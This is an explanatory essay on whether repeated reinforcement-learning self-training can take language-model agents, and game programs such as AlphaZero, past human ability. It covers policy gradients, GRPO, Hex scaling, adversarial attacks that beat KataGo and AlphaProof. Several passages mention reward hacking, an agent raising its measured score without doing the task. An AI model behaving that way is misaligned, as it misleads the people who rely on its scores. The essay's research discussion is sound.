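# Whether repeated self-training can take a language-model agent past human ability

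## What is the training step, and what could repeating it lead to?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until a task is over. Developers improve such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One cycle of this is a training step. Developers repeat the step many times, which could take the agent past human ability and keep improving it, bring it to some level where the gains stop, or lead to a breakdown.

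The idea that a machine might improve itself, with each improvement possibly making the next easier, is much older than language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces it to Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" and to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is better. Work on the idea was theoretical for decades, but the field is now crowded. The survey covers 1,250 papers from 2024 onward, and about three quarters of them appeared in 2026.

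In the simplest case, the tasks, the reward and the training method stay fixed. An agent might also start to supply some or all of these itself, and each one it supplies may change what repeated training can achieve.

### Policy, agent, episode and reward

A language model takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. If each token is treated as an action, the model is a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The survey by Chen and colleagues reserves the word "agent" for a model inside a loop, where it observes tool outputs or files, acts on them, and continues until some stopping condition is met. By that definition, a model that answers once and stops is not yet an agent.

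Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained an agent of this kind, as described in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025). They used AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine consumer apps, such as email, payments and music, with 457 functions that a program can call. In a typical task, the user owes two friends money for a trip, the friends have texted the amounts, and the agent has to find the messages and pay the right people. The agent writes short pieces of Python code, and AppWorld runs each piece and returns the output, for up to 40 exchanges in training. An episode is one complete attempt, from the request to the final score.

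The score comes from unit tests, small programs that check whether the requested changes happened, whether anything else changed that should not have, and whether the final answer is right. The fraction of tests passed, a number between 0 and 1, is the reward. A check of this sort, which sits outside the model and decides whether an answer is right, is a verifier. (Some writers are stricter and keep the word for checks that come with a guarantee, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Unit tests fall a little short of that, since a test only catches what its writer thought of.)

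The training set had only 24 scenarios in three variants each, or 72 tasks, and the model attempted each task six times per round. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, completed 39.2% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test set. After training it completed 71.3%, ahead of OpenAI's much larger o1 at 61.9%. On a harder test set, with apps that never appeared in training, its rate rose from 21.0% to 45.7%. These scores date from March 2025 and matter mainly for showing what the training did to one modest model. The trained agent looked up documentation about 60% more often, and words like "assuming" became about thirty times rarer in its written reasoning. Rewarding the model for passing unit tests was enough to produce both changes, though the reward did not target either one.

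### From scores to weights

The basic recipe for turning scores into new weights is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out for small neural networks. For an episode with one reward at the end, and in present-day notation, it reads:

Δθ = α · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the model's weights and Δθ is the change to them. R is the episode's reward, and b is the baseline against which R counts as good or bad. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the change. The token at position t is aₜ, everything before it is sₜ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave that token. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. The sum Σₜ runs over all the tokens the model produced. The episode also includes text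 returned by the apps, but the sum skips it because the model did not choose it.

So if R is above b, every token of the episode gets a push upward, and if R is below b, every token gets a push downward. This is crude, because a successful episode may contain three blunders and a lucky recovery, and the blunders get pushed upward too. Williams noted that the episodic version in effect spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before, and that it was especially slow in simulations. It still works because blunders turn up more often in bad episodes than in good ones, so over many episodes the net push on them is downward.

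Williams proved that the average of these updates points in the direction that raises expected reward, which makes REINFORCE a policy gradient method. The result holds for any baseline b that does not depend on the action taken, and a well-chosen baseline makes the updates less noisy. For example, suppose a policy with a single weight picks the right one of two actions with probability 0.25, and the reward is 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The average update is 0.1875α with either b = 0 or b = 0.25, but its variance is less than half as large with b = 0.25.

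So where should the baseline come from? Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict the score, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with it. The method introduced there, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same task and takes the group's own average as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores lie apart. The result is the advantage of an attempt, and it takes the place of (R − b) in the formula:

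advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO also limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, and it penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a task and two of them pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. The two large pushes up and the six small pushes down add up to zero. (The figure of 0.43 comes from dividing by the group size, the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. Software that divides by seven instead of eight gets 0.46, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

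Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general formula for pass/fail rewards. If a share p of the attempts passes, each correct attempt gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer result therefore gets the larger weight in magnitude. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that success gets +2.65, and if seven succeed, the one failure gets −2.65.

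When zero or all eight attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes no gradient. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the term "silent group" for this case, and such groups are common. An agent that solves a task a quarter of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 10% of groups. If it solves the task only one time in a hundred, or fails it only one time in a hundred, about 92% of groups are silent. *DAPO* (2025) reports that all-correct groups became steadily more frequent as training went on. Its method discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of tasks with mixed results. This saves computation, but the agent still learns nothing from a task it never solves.

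Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. The Apple team's method skips it and compares each attempt with the average of the others. When Chen and colleagues put the division back, the score on AppWorld fell from 71.3% to 61.9%. They think this is probably because dividing gives too much weight to tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

### Repeating the step

However the details go, a training step takes one set of weights and returns another:

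θₙ₊₁ = F(θₙ)

F consists of the tasks, the reward and the training method, so it stays fixed as long as they do. The sequence then depends only on F, the starting weights and the randomness that sampling adds to each step.

A fixed point is a policy that F leaves unchanged. If we ignore the penalty for drift, a simple example for GRPO is a policy that solves some of its tasks every time and never solves the others. All attempts at a given task then earn the same reward, so the weights stop changing. Such a policy may still perform poorly.

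Mroueh's analysis puts numbers on a less trivial case. Let p₀ be the starting model's success rate on a task, and let β be the strength of the penalty that ties the policy to that model. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the success rate after round n is:

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁)))))

If the success rate starts at p₀ = 0.25 and β = 2, it rises to 51%, then falls to 48% and stays there. With β = 1, it rises to 77%, then climbs slowly and levels off near 81%. The model, the task and the verifier are the same in both runs, and only β, the strength of the tie, differs. A success rate that starts at zero stays at zero for any β.

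This is an idealisation, because each round solves for the best possible policy, which real training only approximates, and the formula ignores GRPO's limit on single updates. But when Mroueh trained a small model on grade-school mathematics problems, average success rose from 21% to 37.5%, and individual problems behaved roughly as the formula suggests. Success rates on some problems rose quickly to 100%, others swung up and down, and those that started at zero hardly moved. Updating the reference model could also raise the ceiling. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that does this, replacing the reference with the current policy after each stretch of training. In Mroueh's mathematical model, a fixed point always lies above the reference's success rate, so each replacement should leave room for a further rise, up to 100% on that task.

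Repeating the training step might bring the agent to a fixed point below human level, either because it never solves the tasks that would teach it more or because training keeps it too close to the starting model. It might also reach a fixed point above human level. The mathematics is the same in both cases because F doesn't include human ability. Which one occurs depends on the tasks, the reward and the starting model. For instance, a perfect score on AppWorld would presumably show only the competence of a careful person with plenty of time.

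Growth without bound is a much stronger claim than steady improvement. If successive gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total keeps rising but never reaches 2. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any level, though very slowly. A rising curve therefore does not rule out a ceiling, and a plateau (a stretch with little or no gain) does not prove that there is one. No fixed set of tasks could show unbounded growth, because the score stops at 100%, so somebody or something would have to keep supplying harder tasks.

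The weights might also never settle. In Mroueh's model, the success rate can overshoot, fall back and overshoot again. Cycling can also arise when the reward for one attempt depends on the other attempts in its group, as with a bonus for giving the same answer as the rest. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that the GRPO update then contains a rotational part, so it does not climb any single objective. This rotation need not cause cycling, and in the paper's worked examples the updates do settle, though REINFORCE and GRPO settle in different places on the same reward.

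The last possibility is collapse, a lasting fall in true performance while training continues. The measured reward can keep rising during a collapse if the agent finds a way to raise its score without doing the task (reward hacking). Convergence proofs can rule out some of these outcomes for some versions of F, and long training runs can show which ones occur in practice.

### Superhuman at what?

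"Past human ability" can mean two things. A system is superhuman at a stated task or field if it does better there than the best human experts, as pocket calculators have done at long multiplication for half a century. A generally superhuman system would do better than the best experts across nearly all intellectual work. Evidence that a system is superhuman at one task doesn't necessarily show that it is generally superhuman, because the training step directly trains it only on the tasks included. Any improvement on other tasks comes from transfer, which has to be measured. The AppWorld agent's gains on unfamiliar apps are transfer, but only from phone apps to other phone apps.

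### Three kinds of "own reward"

People often describe these agents as learning from their own rewards, but they use the phrase for different kinds of training. In one, the agent produces the attempts and a verifier scores them. The AppWorld agent learns this way, from tests written by people. In another, the agent also does the scoring, by grading its own transcripts or taking a vote among its own answers, which is self-reward in the proper sense. In a third, the agent invents the tasks, as when one copy of the model writes problems and another solves them. Invented tasks still need a score, which can come from a verifier or from the model's own opinion, so a system may create its own tasks and still depend wholly on people for its scores, or the reverse.

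*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as self-improvement. Its definition requires only that the loop run without continuous human supervision, and it allows outside verifiers and even teacher models. This is too loose for asking about the limits of self-improvement, since a verifier brings in information that the model may lack, though it is a reasonable way to define a research field. Chen and colleagues rank the possible signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher. The papers they compare also differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

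*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) considers a model that trains purely to imitate its own outputs. At best, such a model reproduces the distribution it started from, so it gains nothing. It can improve only if something favours some outputs over others. A verifier does this using outside information, and the model can do it using its own judgement, by voting on or grading its answers. It takes self-reward experiments to find out whether the answers the model picks are better than its unassisted output, and whether they stay better after many rounds.

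### Two senses of "bootstrapping"

The word "bootstrapping" is ambiguous in the same way, with a technical sense in reinforcement learning and a popular one. In the technical sense, a method bootstraps when it updates one estimate from another estimate, without waiting for the final result. Suppose a second network predicts, halfway through an episode, that the agent will end with a score of 0.4, and after the next action it predicts 0.6. A bootstrapping method can credit that action with +0.2 before the episode ends, but errors in the predictions then affect the training. On AppWorld, PPO with such a network reached 50.8%, below every reinforcement-learning method tested there that took its baseline from finished attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the PPO version also needed more tuning.

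In the popular sense, a system bootstraps when it improves its own ability with no outside help. Much of the excitement and worry about self-training concerns this sense. The word is often used in a milder sense. Yang and colleagues, for example, picture a future in which humans "only bootstrap the system", meaning that they start it up, after which it improves by itself and perhaps passes human-level intelligence. They present this as a vision rather than a result.

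A method can bootstrap in one sense but not the other. PPO with a value network and a human-written test suite updates estimates from other estimates, but it depends on outside help at every step. The best version of the AppWorld agent does not bootstrap in either sense. Its baseline comes from finished attempts, and people wrote its tasks, tests and training algorithm.

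## Why might repeated self-training improve an agent without bound?

The case for unbounded improvement rests mainly on board games, where programs that learned only by playing against themselves went from random moves to superhuman play within days. The argument has four premises:

1. A model can find better answers than its first guess if it searches ahead, or if it makes many attempts and something picks out the best one.
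2. Training can turn those better answers into the model's new first guess.
3. A model with better first guesses also searches better, so the next round finds better answers still.
4. Nothing in this procedure refers to human ability, so human level is not a natural place for it to stop.

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes this loop. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, has a policy that suggests moves immediately and a slow search that uses those suggestions to look ahead. Training teaches the policy to predict what the search will choose. As the policy improves, so does the search that relies on it, and the policy "chases this moving target". Christiano calls the slow step capability amplification and thinks it could work outside games. A question-answering model might split a hard question into parts, answer each part in a separate call and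 combine the results. Training would then teach the model to give the combined answer directly. He hoped that a system could become more capable this way while keeping the aims its designers wanted. But he did not think it would be easy, and *Capability amplification* (2019) rates the problem as less tractable than the others he had outlined.

Christiano doesn't claim that the improvement is unbounded. He writes that AlphaGo Zero "converges towards a fixed point" of its search, which would be a policy whose first guess is already as good as anything the search can find. More training on the search results would then no longer improve the model. The argument for unbounded improvement therefore depends on search continuing to beat the model's first guess at every level of ability.

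### How much does each round add?

Whether there is a ceiling, and how soon it shows, depends on how the gains change from round to round. Suppose the first round adds one unit of ability, and compare three rules for the gains that follow:

| Gain in each later round | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times the previous gain | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
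| 1/n in round n | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| 10% of current ability, starting from 10 | 15.9 | about 138,000 | a number with 415 digits |

If the first gain is 1 and each later gain is 0.9 times the one before, the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 but never passes it. If the gains are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total grows without bound, but it doesn't pass 10 until round 12,367 and takes about 272 million rounds to reach 20. The unbounded total therefore stays below the bounded one for thousands of rounds. Gains proportional to current ability grow exponentially, which is what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion.

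The four premises are consistent with all of these rules. "A better model searches better" is true in every row of the table, because ability rises in every round. Showing more than steady improvement requires a further claim about how fast the gains shrink or grow.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started AlphaGo Zero from a neural network with random weights and gave it the rules of Go but no human games. The network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v that estimates who will win.

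Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of the average value that earlier simulations found after that move and a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move. The bonus favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet explored much. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

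Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result z. The sum over moves pulls the network's initial move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, and c‖θ‖² keeps the weights small. Unlike REINFORCE, training towards π gives each move its own target, so a blunder need not become more likely just because the game was won.

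After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

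To measure how much the search contributes, the team also rated the trained network without it. They used Elo, a scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The full program scored 5,185, and the network alone scored 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. After 40 days of training, search still improved on the policy's first guess by more than 2,000 points, so the policy, though very strong, had not caught up with its target.

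The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from nothing. At least in Go, imitating experts limited a program in a way that self-play did not.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with the same algorithm and network design and almost no other changes between games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*). Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips producing the games. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo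 Zero. In chess, it searched 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. This fits the premise that better first guesses improve search, since a good network lets the search skip most bad moves.

These were separate networks, however. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. The training method was general, but each run produced a player that was superhuman at one game. Chess also has a ceiling. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and 839 of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish were draws. Two perfect players would presumably draw every game, however much more they trained.

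### Hex, where the ceiling is visible

Nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from perfect play, so it's hard to tell whether their progress is slowing because of the method or the game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided this problem by choosing Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could directly measure how far a program was from perfect play.

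Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had saved versions of them play about 700 million games against each other. In each training run, the model started with random play, improved steeply and then levelled off. Among the best models at each level of compute, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. The gains continued smoothly until the models reached perfect play, then stopped. On the 9×9 board, the fastest model reached perfect play in under three hours on a single graphics card.

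To connect this to the table of gains, suppose every round of training uses the same amount of compute. The total after n rounds is then proportional to n, so if each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 points, the next round adds roughly 217/n points. These gains follow the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, multiplied by a constant, until the agent reaches perfect play. A single network could do worse, since Jones's 500-point figure describes the best of many networks of different sizes.

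The choice of unit matters here. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. It also notes that the curve becomes a power law if one measures playing strength by the odds of winning. On Jones's figures, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 18. So the same results can look like shrinking gains in Elo and like accelerating gains in odds. Any claim that ability grows exponentially, or that it is levelling off, has to say what it is measuring. (The ceiling is less sensitive to this. Perfect play is perfect in any unit.)

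A larger board would raise the ceiling, but perfect play on it takes much more compute. Each added row and column multiplied the compute needed by about seven. If that continued from 9×9 to 19×19, the usual size for Go, the largest board would need 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, times as much compute as the smallest. This extrapolates well beyond Jones's data and applies only to Hex.

Jones also varied how much the models searched during play. More search helped a fixed model a good deal, but the benefit flattened out. Ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the search, so training on the results of search lets a later model match an earlier one while searching less.

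### What a game supplies

Board games suit this kind of training better than most tasks do, partly because their rules are exact. A program can look many moves ahead in simulation and be sure that the real game would unfold as simulated. An agent that sends emails or runs experiments can't simulate the results of its actions nearly as accurately.

The result of a game is also certain. A reader commenting on Christiano's post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, points out that somebody eventually wins, which keeps the learned predictions from departing from reality. Even two players moving at random will produce a winner, so the program gets a usable signal from its first game. A model that splits questions into parts and combines its own answers has no such final check, so it may become more and more confident in a mistake.

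In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the difficulty adjusts without anyone having to write harder tasks. Two equally matched copies of a Go program also avoid GRPO's problem of silent groups, because every game has a winner and a loser, whether the copies are beginners or superhuman.

AlphaZero shows that human level is not a barrier to self-training when these conditions hold. But its success depended heavily on them, so it is risky to treat it as evidence that self-training in general goes far past human level.

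### Exploits against superhuman Go programs

Despite these advantages, self-play can leave serious weaknesses. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play and plays at a superhuman level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program built only to beat it. The attacker steers the game until a group of KataGo's stones forms a closed loop, then surrounds and captures the group, which KataGo misjudges as safe until it is too late. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 973 out of 1,000 when KataGo could search 4,096 positions per move.

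That second result counts against the premise that search finds better answers than the first guess. Search normally makes KataGo much stronger, but it relies on the same network to evaluate positions, and the network is wrong about these ones. The error could also persist through any number of self-play games, because an opponent with the same weakness wouldn't have learned to exploit it. The loop could settle at a fixed point far from perfect play, and the agent's rating wouldn't reveal this. Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will usually beat C. Jones notes that ratings can be meaningless in games like rock-paper-scissors, where this assumption fails.

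Adversarial training, in which the program learns from positions that such attacks produce, helped at first. The original attacker then won only 118 of 2,000 games against the updated network without search, and none of 400 when the network searched. But after further training, the attacker could beat the updated networks too. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after KataGo's developer added positions from newer attacks to the training in February 2024, another attacker still won 56% of its games against a later version that searched 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had won more often, so the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

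KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary opponents. But its weakness suggests that "superhuman" describes performance against the kinds of opponents a program has played, and that more rounds of the same self-play won't necessarily fix what self-play missed. The improvement came from people outside the self-play loop, who built programs to look for the weakness.

### Proofs instead of games

Mathematics has exact rules and certain results, but no opponent. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose core program accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Each action is a short command that advances the proof and lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests actions and estimates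 how hard the remaining problem is, and a tree search uses both.

Before self-training, AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps of human-written proofs. AlphaProof also needed a supply of problems, since mathematics has no single starting position from which all others follow. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. Some translations changed the meaning, but they were still valid exercises because AlphaProof could try either to prove or to disprove each statement.

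The main training phase used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. Success on competition problems outside the training set rose throughout. By the end, the system solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with only 300 search simulations per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. This is good evidence from outside games that training can turn the results of search into better first guesses. Hubert and colleagues start their curves at the model that had learned only from human proofs, so the gain clearly came from reinforcement learning.

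At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one in the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry, and the total score matched that of a silver medallist. The computation took days, far longer than the contestants had. The result is therefore better evidence for the self-training mechanism than for any claim about passing the best humans.

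The supply of problems seems to have been a constraint. As training went on, AlphaProof proved or disproved more of its 80 million statements, until only a fraction remained undecided. For the hardest Olympiad problems, it took a step towards setting its own tasks by generating variants of the target problem and training on them. This added about 15 percentage points on two benchmarks compared with a 12-hour search.

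### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A few months later OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger successor, and some observers suspected a loop like AlphaGo Zero's. They argued in January 2025 that the main use of a model like o1 might be to produce training data for the next model. If o1 reaches a correct answer after many false starts, a developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. The new model then finds that answer quickly and can spend its longer chains of reasoning on harder problems.

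On this view, letting a fixed model think for longer improves its performance immediately, but the gains soon level off, much as they did in Hex, and developers would do better to use the same computing power to make a smarter model. They might keep their most expensive models private and release only cheaper ones trained on the results. This was conjecture about OpenAI's methods, based largely on how fast its models were improving. It shows how the argument could apply to language models, but doesn't establish that it did.

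The conjecture came with the caveat that training of this kind might raise benchmark scores sharply once, after which progress would return to its earlier pace. Far transfer, meaning large gains on tasks quite unlike the training tasks, would be evidence against such a one-time jump. A language model trained on mathematics and programming would need far transfer to become generally superhuman, because much other work has no verifier. AlphaZero did not need it, because the program that trained on chess only had to play chess.

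It is also unclear what would pick out the best attempts in such work, since a book summary or a judgement about economic policy has no test comparable to Lean. Even in mathematics, a check of only the final answer will reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and training will then make that reasoning more likely. Where no check exists, the first premise depends on the model's own judgement of its answers.

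### Is reward enough?

One response is that a sufficiently rich environment would demand every ability, so nobody would need a separate verifier for each. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend a view of this kind in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. Their example is an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. Because the world is complex, doing really well at even this simple task might require the agent to recognise and handle pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help, and eventually invent technology or found a company.

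Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero as their model case. Rewarded only for the result of the game, it learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. They conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in much richer environments would develop general intelligence in the same way. They add that imitating human data could not be enough, since it tends to limit an agent to what people already do.

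The hypothesis does not imply the conjecture. The best possible pebble collector may well be extremely intelligent, but a training step that starts from a poor pebble collector may never find that behaviour. The policy can stay at a fixed point where it picks up the nearest pebbles and never discovers anything better. Silver and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that environments can be constructed in which learning fails. Their argument also makes progress depend on what the environment demands, so progress would be bounded wherever those demands run out, as they do in Hex.

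Alexander's published reply, *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, raises a different difficulty. Silver and colleagues argue that reward is enough for each of several abilities, such as perception, language and social intelligence, and then generalise to all of intelligence. Alexander considers an ability they don't list, designing reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so an artificial general intelligence should be able to do it too, and if reward is enough, some environment should reward an agent for doing it. He thinks proponents ought to show that such an environment exists before they call reinforcement learning a direct path to general intelligence. He takes no position on whether machines will manage it.

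Alexander counts an agent as designing a new agent only if it writes the code. Having its weights changed during training does not count, just as a person who reads a book has not designed a new person. AlphaZero grew far stronger at chess, but its training algorithm stayed exactly as DeepMind had written it, and skill at chess was no help in improving that algorithm. This distinction matters for the growth rates in the table because exponential growth requires each gain to be proportional to current ability. Such gains are easier to explain if the ability being trained includes the ability to design better training.

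## What does the mathematics of policy gradients guarantee?

If the tasks, the reward and the training method stay fixed, and every episode earns a reward between 0 and 1, repeated training cannot raise expected reward above 1. If expected reward also never falls from one training step to the next, it must converge to some value. For example, an agent that starts at 0.2 can gain at most 0.8, so no more than 80 training steps can add 0.01 each.

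Expected reward could level off at 1 or far below what the best possible policy would earn. Reaching 1 could take superhuman ability, for instance if the tasks included theorems that nobody has proved. But once an agent reached 1, further improvement would not increase its reward.

Unbounded growth therefore needs tasks or rewards that keep growing. In self-play, the task gets harder as the agent improves, because the opponent is part of the task and improves too. Two equally strong copies of a Go program each win about half their games, so expected reward barely changes while playing strength rises by thousands of Elo points. The argument also doesn't apply to a reward with no upper limit, such as money earned, though the world may still limit how much an agent can get.

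### Guaranteed improvement

The argument above assumes that training never makes the agent worse. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a sufficiently cautious method has this property. Their method starts with the current policy and a proposed policy that seems better, and mixes the two. With probability m, the agent takes its next action from the proposed policy, and otherwise it follows the current one. If J is expected reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward, then:

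J(new) − J(old) ≥ (m / (1 − γ)) · (A − 2mγε / (1 − γ(1 − m)))

The discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) actions still matter, or 100 if γ = 0.99. The advantage of an action is how much better the agent can expect to do after taking it than it does on average from the same position. GRPO's advantage is a rough estimate of this for a whole attempt. In each position, the proposed policy's actions have an average advantage. A is the mean of this average across the positions that the current policy reaches, and ε is its largest absolute value in any single position.

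The subtracted term is a penalty for changing the policy. It is needed because A only covers positions that the current policy reaches, and a different action may lead to other positions, where the proposed policy could be bad. For small m, the gain grows in proportion to m and the penalty in proportion to m², so if A is positive, a small enough mixture is always an improvement.

The guaranteed improvement can be very slow. If the largest reward is 1, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, Kakade and Langford recommend an m of 0.00025. The agent then follows the better policy for only one action in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

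Kakade and Langford also used the bounded-reward argument to show that their method stops. The procedure that proposes policies may fall short of the best available proposal by some tolerance. Every update raises the expected reward by at least a fixed amount, so with rewards up to 1, the number of updates is at most 72 divided by the square of the tolerance. This limit is 7,200 updates for a tolerance of 0.1 and 720,000 for 0.01.

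Neural-network training doesn't produce mixtures of two policies, so Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any new policy:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C·d², where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

Here J is the total discounted reward without rescaling. L is a prediction of J that assumes the new policy reaches the same positions as often as the old one did. The distance d is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any position, and ε is now the largest advantage of any action in absolute value. The right-hand side equals J(old) when the new policy is the same as the old one, so choosing the policy that maximises it never lowers expected reward.

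The penalty is large for long episodes. L can exceed J(old) by at most 2dε/(1 − γ), so the inequality can guarantee an improvement only if d is below (1 − γ)/(2γ). This limit is about 0.005 when 100 future actions matter and 0.0005 when 1,000 do. A language-model agent may produce thousands of tokens in an episode, and each token counts as an action.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps with this penalty would be very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces it with a fixed limit on how far the policy may move. This limit applies to the average change over the positions visited, so the policy can still change a great deal in a rare position. TRPO also estimates advantages from sampled episodes, whereas the proof assumes exact values. The proof therefore does not cover TRPO, although the algorithm usually improved steadily in their experiments on simulated robots and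 Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a weaker guarantee for steps of this kind, a bound on how much worse the policy can get.

The bound is still the usual starting point for language-model methods, including those in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). GRPO's limit on changes to a token's probability serves a similar purpose, but its penalty for drift usually ties the policy to the original model rather than to the previous step. These guarantees concern the reward as scored, so they don't protect against reward hacking.

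### Does training reach the best policy?

An agent could improve at every step and still level off at a mediocre policy. The strongest results ruling this out are for a "tabular softmax" policy, a table with a separate adjustable number for every action in every position. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that are never exactly zero. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that gradient ascent on such a table converges to the best policy if the steps are small enough. This is surprising because expected reward, plotted against the numbers in the table, is not a simple hill.

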